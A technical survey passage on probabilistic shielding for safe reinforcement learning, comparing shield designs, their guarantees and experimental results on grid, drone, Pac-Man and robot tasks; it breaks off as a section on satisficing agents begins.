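The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all other branches. It adds up the incurred risk, which is the extra crash probability due to the agent's choices so far:

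$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Here h is the history up to step k, Pr(h) is its probability given the agent's choices, and s is its final state. After h, the agent chooses d, which may be a probability distribution over actions. V_min is the lowest crash probability achievable from a state, and Q_min is the lowest still achievable after the choice. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where ν is the threshold and s₀ is the initial state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

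The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It starts from V_max(s₀), the highest crash probability that any policy could produce, and adds up how far the agent's choices have lowered it:

$$\text{incurred safety}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big)$$

A risky choice is allowed only if this total is at least V_max(s₀) − ν.

The fatal action has an incurred risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in each of the two rooms. The optimistic shield allows the action in both, so the agent can die with probability 1. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.5, and the fatal action adds none, so the shield blocks it in both rooms.

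The warehouse robot is an easier case. With a crash limit of 0.05 and an unavoidable risk of 0.0199, the optimistic shield can allow up to 0.0301 of additional risk. It lets the robot drive fast on the first stretch, which adds 0.0297, but then blocks driving fast on the second, which would add another 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0288. The pessimistic shield starts from a risk of 0.0784, which the robot must lower by 0.0284. Driving slowly on the first stretch lowers it by 0.0288, so the robot can then drive at any speed. The table shows the results for a robot that always proposes driving fast.

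| Shield | What the robot does | Crash probability | Expected reward | Acceptable deterministic policies it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safest actions only | slow, slow | 0.0199 | 1.99 | "slow, fast" and "fast, slow" |
| δ-shield, δ = 0.3 | fast, slow | 0.0496 | 2.96 | "slow, fast" |
| δ-shield, δ = 0.2 | fast, fast | 0.0784 | 3.92 | none |
| Pessimistic | slow, fast | 0.0496 | 2.98 | "fast, slow" |
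| Optimistic | fast, slow | 0.0496 | 2.96 | none |

For deterministic policies, the optimistic shield is ideal here, since it leaves all three acceptable policies unchanged and corrects the unacceptable one. It can do this because a robot with a deterministic policy has only one way to proceed without crashing, so there are no hidden branches. The pessimistic shield happens to produce slightly more reward because it forces the robot to save its risk for the second stretch.

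Hidden branches appear when the robot randomises. Suppose it tosses a coin to pick its first speed and then always drives fast. After either result, the incurred risk is below 0.0301, so the optimistic shield never blocks an action. But the robot's overall crash probability is 0.064, which exceeds the limit.

Heck and colleagues prove the general version of this pattern. The optimistic shield never changes an acceptable policy, but its only safety guarantee is that some acceptable policy could have produced the same choices in the current run. The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the threshold, but it may block an acceptable policy whenever an unacceptable one could have produced the same choices so far.

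### Saturated shields and how to build them

In the two rooms, a shield could allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2. This shield is safe, but allowing any more policies would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. Allowing the fatal action only in room 2 would be just as good. A shield could also allow it with probability up to p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2, since the total probability of taking it is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

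A saturated shield keeps the guarantee of the pessimistic one and is at least as permissive. But an MDP usually has many saturated shields, which divide the permitted risk differently between branches, as the courier could divide its risk between rainy and dry days. The definition includes no criterion for choosing among them. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so they work towards one incrementally, using examples of the agent's behaviour.

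The offline construction uses a log of past runs. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the log one choice at a time. For each choice, a program tentatively permits it, along with the choices that led up to it. It then computes the highest crash probability that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield:

$$V(h)=\max\Big\{V_{\min}(s),\;\max_{d\text{ permitted after }h}\;\sum_{a,s'}d(a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(h\,d\,a\,s')\Big\}$$

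where s is the last state of the history h. If the value at the start is within the threshold, the new choice stays. Otherwise the program discards it. In the two rooms, the fatal action that appears first in the log gets permission and the other doesn't. The order of the log therefore matters, because an early choice that brings the agent little benefit can use up risk that a later one needed.

The online construction needs no log. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each run, the program checks the choices the agent proposed and adds those that fit within the threshold to the allowed actions. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time but may allow it on later runs.

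Updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it would let the agent use a new permission at once. If the coin sends the agent to room 1, the program permits the fatal action there because nothing risky is allowed in room 2. It would likewise permit the fatal action in room 2 if the coin sent the agent there. An agent that proposes the fatal action everywhere would then die on every run, even though each shield was safe on its own.

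### Results for the corridor, drone and battery

The corridor is a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. The drone has to reach its targets while avoiding obstacles and a zone where it can collide with other drones. This task also has a larger version. In the power-management task, the goal is to serve as many requests as possible before a device's battery runs out. In each environment, at least one policy has no risk.

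Heck and colleagues tested the shields with three kinds of agent. A greedy agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, a timid one had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and a third acted at random. The table gives the greedy agent's probability of reaching a bad state and, in brackets, the share of its proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Environment and unshielded probability | Limit | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield | Online shield |
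| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, 0.125 | 0.05 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| | 0.1 | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| | 0.2 | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (97%) | 0.125 (94%) |
| Drone, 0.240 | 0.01 | 0.001 (21%) | 0.010 (22%) | 0.009 (21%) |
| | 0.05 | 0.001 (21%) | 0.050 (26%) | 0.049 (25%) |
| | 0.2 | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Power management, 0.479 | 0.01 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79%) | 0.010 (79%) |
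| | 0.05 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| | 0.2 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (91%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Larger drone task, 0.912 | 0.01 | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) |
| | 0.05 | 0 (16%) | 0.050 (26%) | 0.050 (25%) |
| | 0.2 | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) | 0.197 (73%) |

The classical shield kept the probability of reaching a bad state at 0 throughout, but it blocked 98% of the greedy agent's actions in the corridor and 79% in the smaller drone task. The pessimistic shield did no better in practice. The original δ-shield was identical to the classical one because a risk-free action was always available. The optimistic shield gave the greedy drone almost no protection, and the drone reached a bad state with probability 0.161 despite a limit of 0.01.

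The additive δ-shield tended to block nearly all risk or none. The power-management agent's risk stayed at 0.479 under every limit, even 0.01, presumably because it came from many actions that each added only a little. In the smaller drone task, relaxing the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 raised the agent's risk from almost zero to its original level.

The offline shield often brought the greedy agent exactly to the limit, at 0.010, 0.050 and 0.200 for the smaller drone task. The greedy drone kept proposing the risky actions it had learned before, and the shield's construction permitted them until no more would fit. The agents were fixed during the tests, so they were not learning to use up the allowed risk as an optimiser uses up a binding constraint. The figures therefore show how much risk the shield admits, not whether an agent would learn to seek it out. They also don't show how well the agents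 did their tasks, since an agent can have most of its actions allowed and still lose the few that mattered for reward.

The offline shield wasn't always the best choice. In the larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, the additive δ-shield allowed more actions than the offline shield and the agent was safer, although nothing guaranteed this result. Without a shield, the timid drone's probability was 0.014, already within the limit of 0.05, but the offline shield still blocked about 15% of its actions. This is probably because the million-step log didn't contain every history the drone could produce.

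A random agent makes this problem worse because it rarely repeats a history. In the smaller drone task, the offline and classical shields both allowed 72% of the random agent's actions. A memoryless version of the offline shield, which permits a choice in a state regardless of how the agent got there, allowed 81% under a limit of 0.2. But in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent only the safest actions, while the offline shield with memory also allowed others.

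Running the shields took a modest amount of computation. On the smaller drone task, the online shield handled about 700 actions a second, including simulation, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. Most offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps.

### Training behind a shield

An agent that learns with a shield in place can adapt to what the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an environment and a fixed shield together form another MDP. Any learning algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP will therefore find the best policy the shield allows, provided it can observe the shield's state where necessary. This argument doesn't apply to a shield that changes during training, such as Heck and colleagues' online shield.

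With a post-shield, the designer also has to decide how the agent should learn from an action that the shield replaced. The designer can punish the proposed action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training with either option. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* likewise finds that exploration is safe only while the agent has a shield.

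A shield can mislead an agent that isn't told when its action has been rejected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes such agents updating their policies as if they had chosen the replacement action themselves. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the agent actually carried out. They add that a post-shield can slow exploration, and that it helps to replace an unsafe action with a similar one or with the agent's second choice.

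In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents usually learned faster. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, a robot found the best route only when it could submit three ranked actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

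Jansen and colleagues trained agents behind the δ-shield on *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost ends the game. The shield's model can leave out which dots Pac-Man has eaten, since they don't affect safety. This reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield's risk calculations covered only the next ten steps. Over a long enough horizon, an event with a small chance of happening at every step becomes almost certain, so a limit on its probability would be nearly as strict as a ban.

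| Maze size and ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

These averages cover 300 training games, so they mostly measure how well the agent did while learning. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

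Jansen and colleagues also lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it when progress resumes. This gets a stuck agent moving, but it also lets the agent take more risks whenever reward is scarce. The safety standard therefore changes with circumstances, as the aspiration level of Simon's decision maker does.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained under shields with different thresholds earned high reward early in training, with few violations, in a grid world with slippery ground and lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava. In another task, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

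*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding a shield only after training can hurt performance, because the shield may force the agent into safe but poor actions. The Pac-Man agent that Neufeld trained on reward alone had the same problem when a supervisor stopped it from eating ghosts.

### Agents that declare their risk in advance

None of these training results shows whether an agent behind a probabilistic shield can find the best acceptable policy. A shield that blocks some acceptable policies may block the best one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the agent specify in advance how much risk to take in each branch.

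The agent's state now includes a number q, the highest crash probability it may still have from that point on. At the start, q is the designer's threshold. Whenever the agent picks an action, or a lottery v over actions, it also assigns an allowance α(s′) to every state that might come next. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy

$$\sum_{a}v(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

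The average allowance at the next step therefore can't exceed the present one. The number β(s′) is a close upper estimate of the lowest crash probability achievable from s′. It has to be an upper estimate because an underestimate would let the agent choose an allowance too low to meet. Ordinary value iteration, the standard way to compute such probabilities, approaches them from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that also give upper bounds.

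In the two rooms, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. With an allowance of 1 it may take the fatal action, with 0.5 it may take it half the time, and with 0 it may not take it at all. Every acceptable policy has a matching assignment, and the unacceptable one has none. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields must allow or block an action without information about what the agent would have done elsewhere, while here the agent sets its allowances for both rooms before it enters either.

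Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy available behind this shield that depends only on the state and the current allowance meets the threshold. They also show that the best such policy earns nearly as much reward as the best acceptable policy in the original problem, and that the gap shrinks as β becomes more accurate. Because the shield enforces the constraint, the agent only has to maximise reward, so standard learning algorithms can search for this policy without a Lagrange multiplier.

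An agent that learns the optimal policy would therefore use its allowance as a planner does. The courier would learn to save its whole allowance for rainy days. Unlike the fixed drones of Heck and colleagues, it would reach the limit because taking risks increases its reward.

The guarantee also covers every policy the agent tries during training, but it only limits the probability of a crash. Training can take thousands of runs, so a designer who wants few crashes has to set a lower threshold for training or train in simulation.

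All of this assumes that the designer knows the probabilities that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield can allow exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case when these probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also does without a complete model, and estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. On navigation tasks, its agents were considerably safer during training than agents whose shield checked one step at a time, and performed equally well.

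## Meeting the threshold while the environment is still unknown

The probabilistic shields of Heck et al. and of Hamel-De le Court et al. need exact transition probabilities. An agent that still has to learn them makes many of its mistakes early, so meeting the threshold only after training may be too late. But the agent's first action could be disastrous, so guaranteeing the threshold from the first episode requires some prior knowledge of the environment. The designer has to supply that knowledge, and the agent has to be more cautious when it has less of it.

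### A drone with a parcel and 62 steps

In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) set out to meet a probability threshold in every training episode, including the first. Their simulated drone flies over an 8-by-8 grid and earns reward for monitoring certain cells. In each 62-step episode, it must also pick up a parcel, deliver it to one of two places and return to base. Each move goes as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips.

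The drone doesn't know these probabilities. It knows which outcomes are possible for each action and which outcome has a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the designer's cautious estimate of the slip rate. Suppose the drone needs d more successful moves to finish its task, has k steps left, and loses at most one step of progress per slip. It can then afford (k − d)/2 slips, because each slip wastes one step and makes another necessary. If it heads straight for its target, it finishes in time with a probability of at least

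$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (k-d)/2\rfloor}\binom{k}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{k-i}$$

With ε = 0.1 and six moves to go, this bound is 0.81 if the drone has eight steps left and 0.48 if it has seven.

Before training, a program removes every action that could leave the drone in a state where the bound is below the threshold. The drone then learns which of the remaining actions bring the most reward. If no actions remain, it heads straight for its target. In the main test, with a threshold of 0.7, it completed the delivery in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes. A drone that learned the task by ordinary trial and error completed it in 35.8%.

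The next table gives the share of episodes with a completed delivery, followed by the average reward late in training. The true slip rate was always 0.1.

| Assumed slip rate | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54.1%, 205.8 | 69.0%, 195.9 | 83.9%, 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, 175.4 | 90.2%, 176.7 | 95.5%, 155.5 |
| 0.2 | 93.6%, 141.6 | 98.1%, 144.1 | 99.0%, 130.6 |

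The drone completed more deliveries than required in every setting, because the bound assumes worse outcomes than the drone usually gets. A higher threshold tends to reduce reward, because it leaves the drone fewer actions to choose from. Overestimating the slip rate makes the drone even more cautious. With an assumed slip rate of 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.99 in practice, and the drone's reward falls by a third.

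All nine settings met their thresholds, but the proof that they must do so has a gap. Suppose a drone with ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7 has seven moves to go and eleven steps left. It may fly one step away from its target, because the bound is then still 0.74, but after that it has to head for the target. If its next six moves succeed, it has two moves to go and four steps left. The rule then lets it fly away once more, because it will still finish with probability 0.73. If every slip sets it back a step, a drone that takes each detour when allowed has a 0.62 probability of finishing, which is below the threshold.

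The proof applies the bound from the drone's last free choice onwards. But a drone that has been lucky gets another free choice and can use it to take more risk for reward, while an unlucky one doesn't recover what it lost. The agent in the four-step example of Könighofer and colleagues could do the same, because a rule that checks only the present state doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken.

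### Tossing a coin before each episode

Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, avoid this problem by keeping two policies apart. One heads straight for the delivery, and the other learns to maximise reward and ignores the delivery altogether. Before each episode, the agent picks the delivery policy with probability

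$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{p}{P_{\text{low}}}\Big)$$

where p is the threshold and P_low is a cautious estimate of how often the delivery policy succeeds. Even if the reward policy never delivers anything, the overall probability of a delivery is then at least p, as long as P_low is not too high.

The agent starts with the delivery policy alone and sets P_low to the lower end of a 99% confidence interval for that policy's success rate. With a threshold of 0.7 and 95 successes in 100 episodes, P_low is 0.86, so the reward policy gets 19% of the episodes. After 950 successes in 1,000, P_low is 0.93 and the share rises to 25%. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, and because the agent recalculates the interval after every episode, the chance that the interval is wrong at some point in training is higher than 1%.

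The designer still needs the same prior knowledge to show that the delivery policy meets the threshold. Lin and colleagues give two ways to show this, a quick formula and a slower step-by-step calculation. For a simpler task with two stops and 17 steps, the formula guarantees a success probability of only 0.359 from the base, while the slower method guarantees 0.798. With a threshold of 0.7, training could begin only if the designer used the slower method.

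In tests on the drone's grid, the switching agent stayed close to its threshold and earned more reward than the agent of Aksaray and colleagues. One reason is that its reward policy learns only over grid positions, while the earlier agent learns over 9,548 combinations of position, progress and time. But these runs lasted 1,000 episodes, against 400,000 in the 2021 test, so they mostly show that the switching agent learns faster. With enough training, a single policy that collects reward on the way to the customer might do better than alternating between two extremes.

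The two methods also distribute failures differently. The earlier drone tries to deliver in every episode, whereas the coin meets the threshold as the courier did when it took the shortcut on a quarter of its runs. Every customer has at least a 0.7 chance of getting a parcel before the toss, but some then depend on a policy that makes no attempt to deliver.

### Why a deadline makes a requirement learnable

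The drone's task has a deadline, which matters for learning. Many LTL formulas, such as G ¬fall, concern runs that never end, and no fixed amount of data is enough to learn them reliably.

Suppose a robot must choose one of two ledges and stay there forever without falling. One ledge is solid. The other gives way with probability p at each step, and the robot doesn't know which is which. However small p is, the weak ledge eventually collapses, so the robot satisfies G ¬fall with probability 1 on the solid ledge and probability 0 on the weak one. If p is one in a million and the robot tests each ledge for 5,000 steps, there is a 99.5% chance that neither collapses and it has to guess. A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because for any length, p could be so small that the weak ledge would probably survive the test.

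With a deadline of 100 steps, the wrong ledge gives way in time with a probability of at most 0.0001, so the robot loses almost nothing by guessing wrong. More generally, if every estimated transition distribution gives each event a probability within η of the true one, the probability of any event within H steps is off by at most Hη. A designer can therefore work out in advance how much data is enough. For the drone's 62 steps and a total error of 0.05, η has to be about 0.0008, which takes a large but finite amount of data.

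Knowing which transitions are possible doesn't remove the difficulty for unbounded formulas. Two actions might both lead very rarely to either the goal or a crash, and the robot learns nothing about which is better until one of these events happens. Knowing a minimum for the transition probabilities helps. If the weak ledge gives way at least 1% of the time at each step, a robot standing on it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 steps, so lasting that long is strong evidence that the robot is standing somewhere else.

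Without such knowledge, a learning method can still approach the best policy eventually, but there is no way to tell when it is close. It can also be safe before it has learned enough by blocking any action not yet shown to be acceptable, as shields built from learned models do.

### Five kinds of learned shield

Goodall and Belardinelli made an early attempt with approximate model-based shielding, which they tried on Atari games in 2023. Their agent learned a neural model of the game, simulated possible futures in it and blocked actions that looked too risky. About 740 simulated futures are enough to estimate the probability of a crash in the model to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but more simulation doesn't reveal whether the model itself is wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that shields of this kind generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

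Later methods have more explicit assumptions. Four of them learn during training or from a simulator, while *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed set of recorded runs.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the method guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A simulator that can sample every action in every state, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | The overall threshold, with a chosen confidence |
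| *ProSh* | No knowledge of the transitions | The average cost budget, plus an excess that depends on errors in the learned costs |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The possible transitions | No overall threshold |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Recorded runs, the possible transitions, and the unsafe and target states | With a chosen confidence, each permitted action leaves the requirement achievable from then on |
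| Ascari and colleagues | Correct safety rules, exact sensors and a set of ready-made manoeuvres | No threshold |

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

*Robust Shielding* samples each action many times in a simulator and computes an interval for each unknown transition probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then keeps the agent within the threshold for any probabilities in these intervals.

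In the two-room example, where the probability of dying may be at most 0.5, the agent must be more cautious when it is unsure of the coin's bias. If it knows the coin is fair, it may always take the fatal action in room 1, provided it never does so in room 2. If it has only seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, the 95% interval for the probability of heads runs from 0.40 to 0.60. The worst case for this plan is a 0.60 chance of room 1, so the agent may take the fatal action there at most 83% of the time. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it may do so up to 98% of the time.

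Sampling cannot prove that an action has no other outcome, so the method needs the possible transitions or their minimum probability. Suppose a grid has 225 cells and five actions, every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05, and the designer wants 95% confidence in the whole model. Even if an action has always led to the same cell, the program needs 315 samples of it before ruling out another outcome.

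Tests of the method covered three kinds of task: streaming media without running out of data, crossing a grid with bombs, and collecting coins in *Pac-Man*. Each task had two versions, and the program took between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. One version of the grid task sets a threshold of 0.99 for the rule that, after touching a bomb, an agent must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another. This rule resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, although that version has no separate rule against touching the bomb.

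The robust shields met their thresholds in these tests, and as the samples increased, the reward rose towards that of a shield with exact probabilities. With too few samples, the intervals in one *Pac-Man* version were so wide that the program couldn't build a shield. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact earned good rewards but often missed its threshold with small and moderate samples. The evaluations used 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is a weak check on a threshold of 0.99. An agent that complied in only 95% of episodes would have a 10% chance of complying in all 45.

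### Declaring the risk in advance

*Robust Shielding* proves that, under some conditions, its shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. Heck and colleagues prove that for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do this in every environment. The results are compatible because the two shields receive different information.

The shields of Heck and colleagues see only the history of the run and the proposed action. Here, as in the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent also declares a risk allowance for every possible next state before the transition happens. The rule for accepting a choice is the same as in that method, with the worst plausible transition probabilities in place of known ones:

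$$\sum_a v(a)\,\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\alpha_a(s')\;\le\;q$$

Here q is the current allowance, v(a) is the probability of picking action a, α_a(s′) is the allowance for the next state s′ after action a, and 𝒫(s,a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities.

The shield can now treat two agents differently even if they reach room 1 by the same route and propose the same fatal action. It allows the action if the agent assigned its whole allowance to room 1 before the coin toss, and stops it if the agent assigned the allowance to room 2. So the claim that the shield allows every safe policy means that each safe policy has some division of the risk under which it passes unchanged. The shield will still stop an agent that follows a safe policy but declares the wrong division.

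The result is exact only if the program has the exact minimum risk from each state. Otherwise the best policy may lose some reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, the estimated minimum risk at the start is 0.02, the largest error in any state's estimate is 0.001, and a run's total reward is between −10 and 10. The loss is then at most about 0.65 points.

If the shield tracks only part of the state, that part must also determine the rest. This is true of *Pac-Man*, where the player's path determines which coins are gone, but not of one streaming task, where the shield does not track a data buffer that changes at random.

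The software also removes some of this freedom. It divides the risk for the agent, giving every possible next state its minimum risk plus the same extra amount, up to a maximum of 1. Each of the two rooms would get 0.5, so the agent could never save its whole allowance for one of them. The courier would get an allowance of 0.05 in either weather and gain 2.0 points over the main road instead of 2.5. This is the same behaviour the nested PCTL formula required. It is better for the pedestrian in the rain, but the courier no longer finds the best policy under the original requirement.

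*ProSh* divides risk in much the same way, though it learns from experience alone. The agent attaches an expected cost y to each action it might take, and the allowance after moving from s to s′ is

$$x' = y - Q(s,a) + Q(s')$$

where Q is a learned estimate of the lowest achievable future cost. Every outcome again gets its own minimum plus an equal surplus. This explains why *ProSh* has a proof of optimality only for deterministic environments, where there is a single outcome and nothing to divide. The paper suggests that an agent could also learn which outcomes deserve more of the risk.

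Its safety guarantee is loose. If the estimate Q is off by at most Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, this excess is 20, while the budgets in the tests were 5 or 10.

The experiments, on six robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with three training runs each, were more encouraging than the bound. *ProSh* stayed within budget throughout training on two speed-limit tasks, and did so after a few steps on two tasks where the robot had to circle inside a boundary. On the two tasks with goals and hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it, and the robot earned less reward than with CPO or FOCOPS. Sauté PPO was consistently safe here but met its budget in only a quarter of the *CRAX* cases, so a method's record on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

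### A shield that changes as the agent explores

The simulator in *Robust Shielding* can start from any state, which a real robot can't do. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, the agent learns from ordinary episodes instead. Every 1,000 episodes, a program updates its probability intervals and rebuilds the shield. The shield normally allows an action if, under the worst plausible probabilities, the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 0.05.

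A cautious shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried along with dangerous ones, because it can't distinguish between them. The agent then never collects the data that would show which of the rarely tried actions are safe. The method therefore lets the agent take a completely random action, with no shield, on 5% of its steps. The agent learns more this way, but it can't meet the threshold during training.

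Each of the five test environments was run 100 times. In crossroads, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In gravity, it collects reward at checkpoints near a gravity well. The table shows how far ahead the shield had to look.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward, unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward, unsafe episodes |
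| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

At the crossroads, shields with horizons of 6 and 75 steps are equally useless because the danger lies beyond both. In the gravity task, lengthening the horizon steadily reduces both risk and reward. Jansen and colleagues had a reason to stop at ten steps, but these results show that a short horizon can miss later dangers.

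Caution about the unknown doesn't always make an agent safer. In an aircraft task where the agent has to keep its distance from another plane, 8.3% of episodes under the final policies were still unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early and gathered data on it, so that route looked safer than the ones it had barely tried, and the shield kept the agent on it. Frequent updates didn't help in a task where an ant has to get around a predator. With an update every 250 episodes, 9.7% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 4.5% for an update every 1,000.

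### When the data are all there is

Sometimes the agent can't explore because experiments would cost too much or hurt someone. Galesloot and colleagues use recorded runs of an existing policy to look for a better one. They compute intervals from the records and remove every action whose worst-case probability of avoiding danger and reaching the target is too low. The new policy copies the old one, without its unsafe actions, wherever the records contain too few examples to justify a change.

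The intervals are wide unless there are many records. If the designer wants 90% confidence in a whole model with 64 states, four actions per state and three outcomes per action, 100 records of an action leave a margin of about 0.22 on each probability. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 1,900 records per action. When no action meets the threshold, the program permits the closest ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

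The tests used four environments, the largest a version of *Pac-Man* with 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded policies did better than unshielded ones mainly when data were scarce. In *Pac-Man*, the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. But scarce data also mean wide intervals, so much of this benefit probably comes from the fallback rule rather than the part of the method that has a proof.

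The requirement was to avoid danger until the agent reaches a target, but the shield can allow every action of a cautious agent that never reaches the target. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses ice with holes in it, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. The shield didn't block these policies because each action left the goal reachable, and an agent can keep the goal reachable forever without reaching it.

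### Judging whole manoeuvres

Ascari and colleagues deal with the short horizon differently. Their agent drives through LogiCity, a simulated town, and chooses among four manoeuvres, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. A safety program already rates single steps by checking the neighbouring cells for pedestrians and forbidden areas. The agent learns the probability that a whole manoeuvre will be safe from the recursion

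$$S(s,o)=E\Big[\,P_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,S(s',o)\big)\Big]$$

where o is the manoeuvre, a is its next step and β_o(s′) is the probability that it ends on reaching s′. So the manoeuvre is safe if this step is safe and either the manoeuvre ends or the rest of it is safe too. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to a single answer, provided that every manoeuvre ends within a fixed number of steps.

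The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours safer manoeuvres but does not enforce a minimum level of safety. For example, if the agent chooses a manoeuvre that is 50% safe 90% of the time and a perfectly safe one otherwise, the shield only lowers the probability of choosing the first to 82%. The agent is then safe 59% of the time.

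Even so, the shield prevented most violations during training. On one map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move whatever it chooses, so if it brakes only when it is next to a pedestrian, it may brake too late. Compared with a shield that checked single steps, the new one reduced violations there by 75% when the agent learned the safety estimates during training, and by 98% when it learned them beforehand. On a larger map, learning them during training reduced violations by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method that chose among the same manoeuvres. Learning them beforehand brought violations close to zero, but someone first has to collect the data, either in a simulator or with an agent without this shield.

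## Agents that stop at good enough

Most of the agents described so far maximised reward within limits set by the designer, and those limits cover only the harms the designer anticipated. The courier's 0.05 limit counts only crashes, so the formula would not keep the courier off a route past a school gate if that route earned the most reward. Some researchers therefore set a sufficient level for the reward too. Once the agent expects to reach that level, it has no reason to look for more.

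### Why maximising a flawed score goes wrong

Suppose a program scores 1,000 delivery routes and picks at random from those with the highest scores. For 990 routes, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. The other ten have true values in the same range, but a mapping error adds 50 points to their scores.

| Routes it picks from | Average true value |
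| --- | --- |
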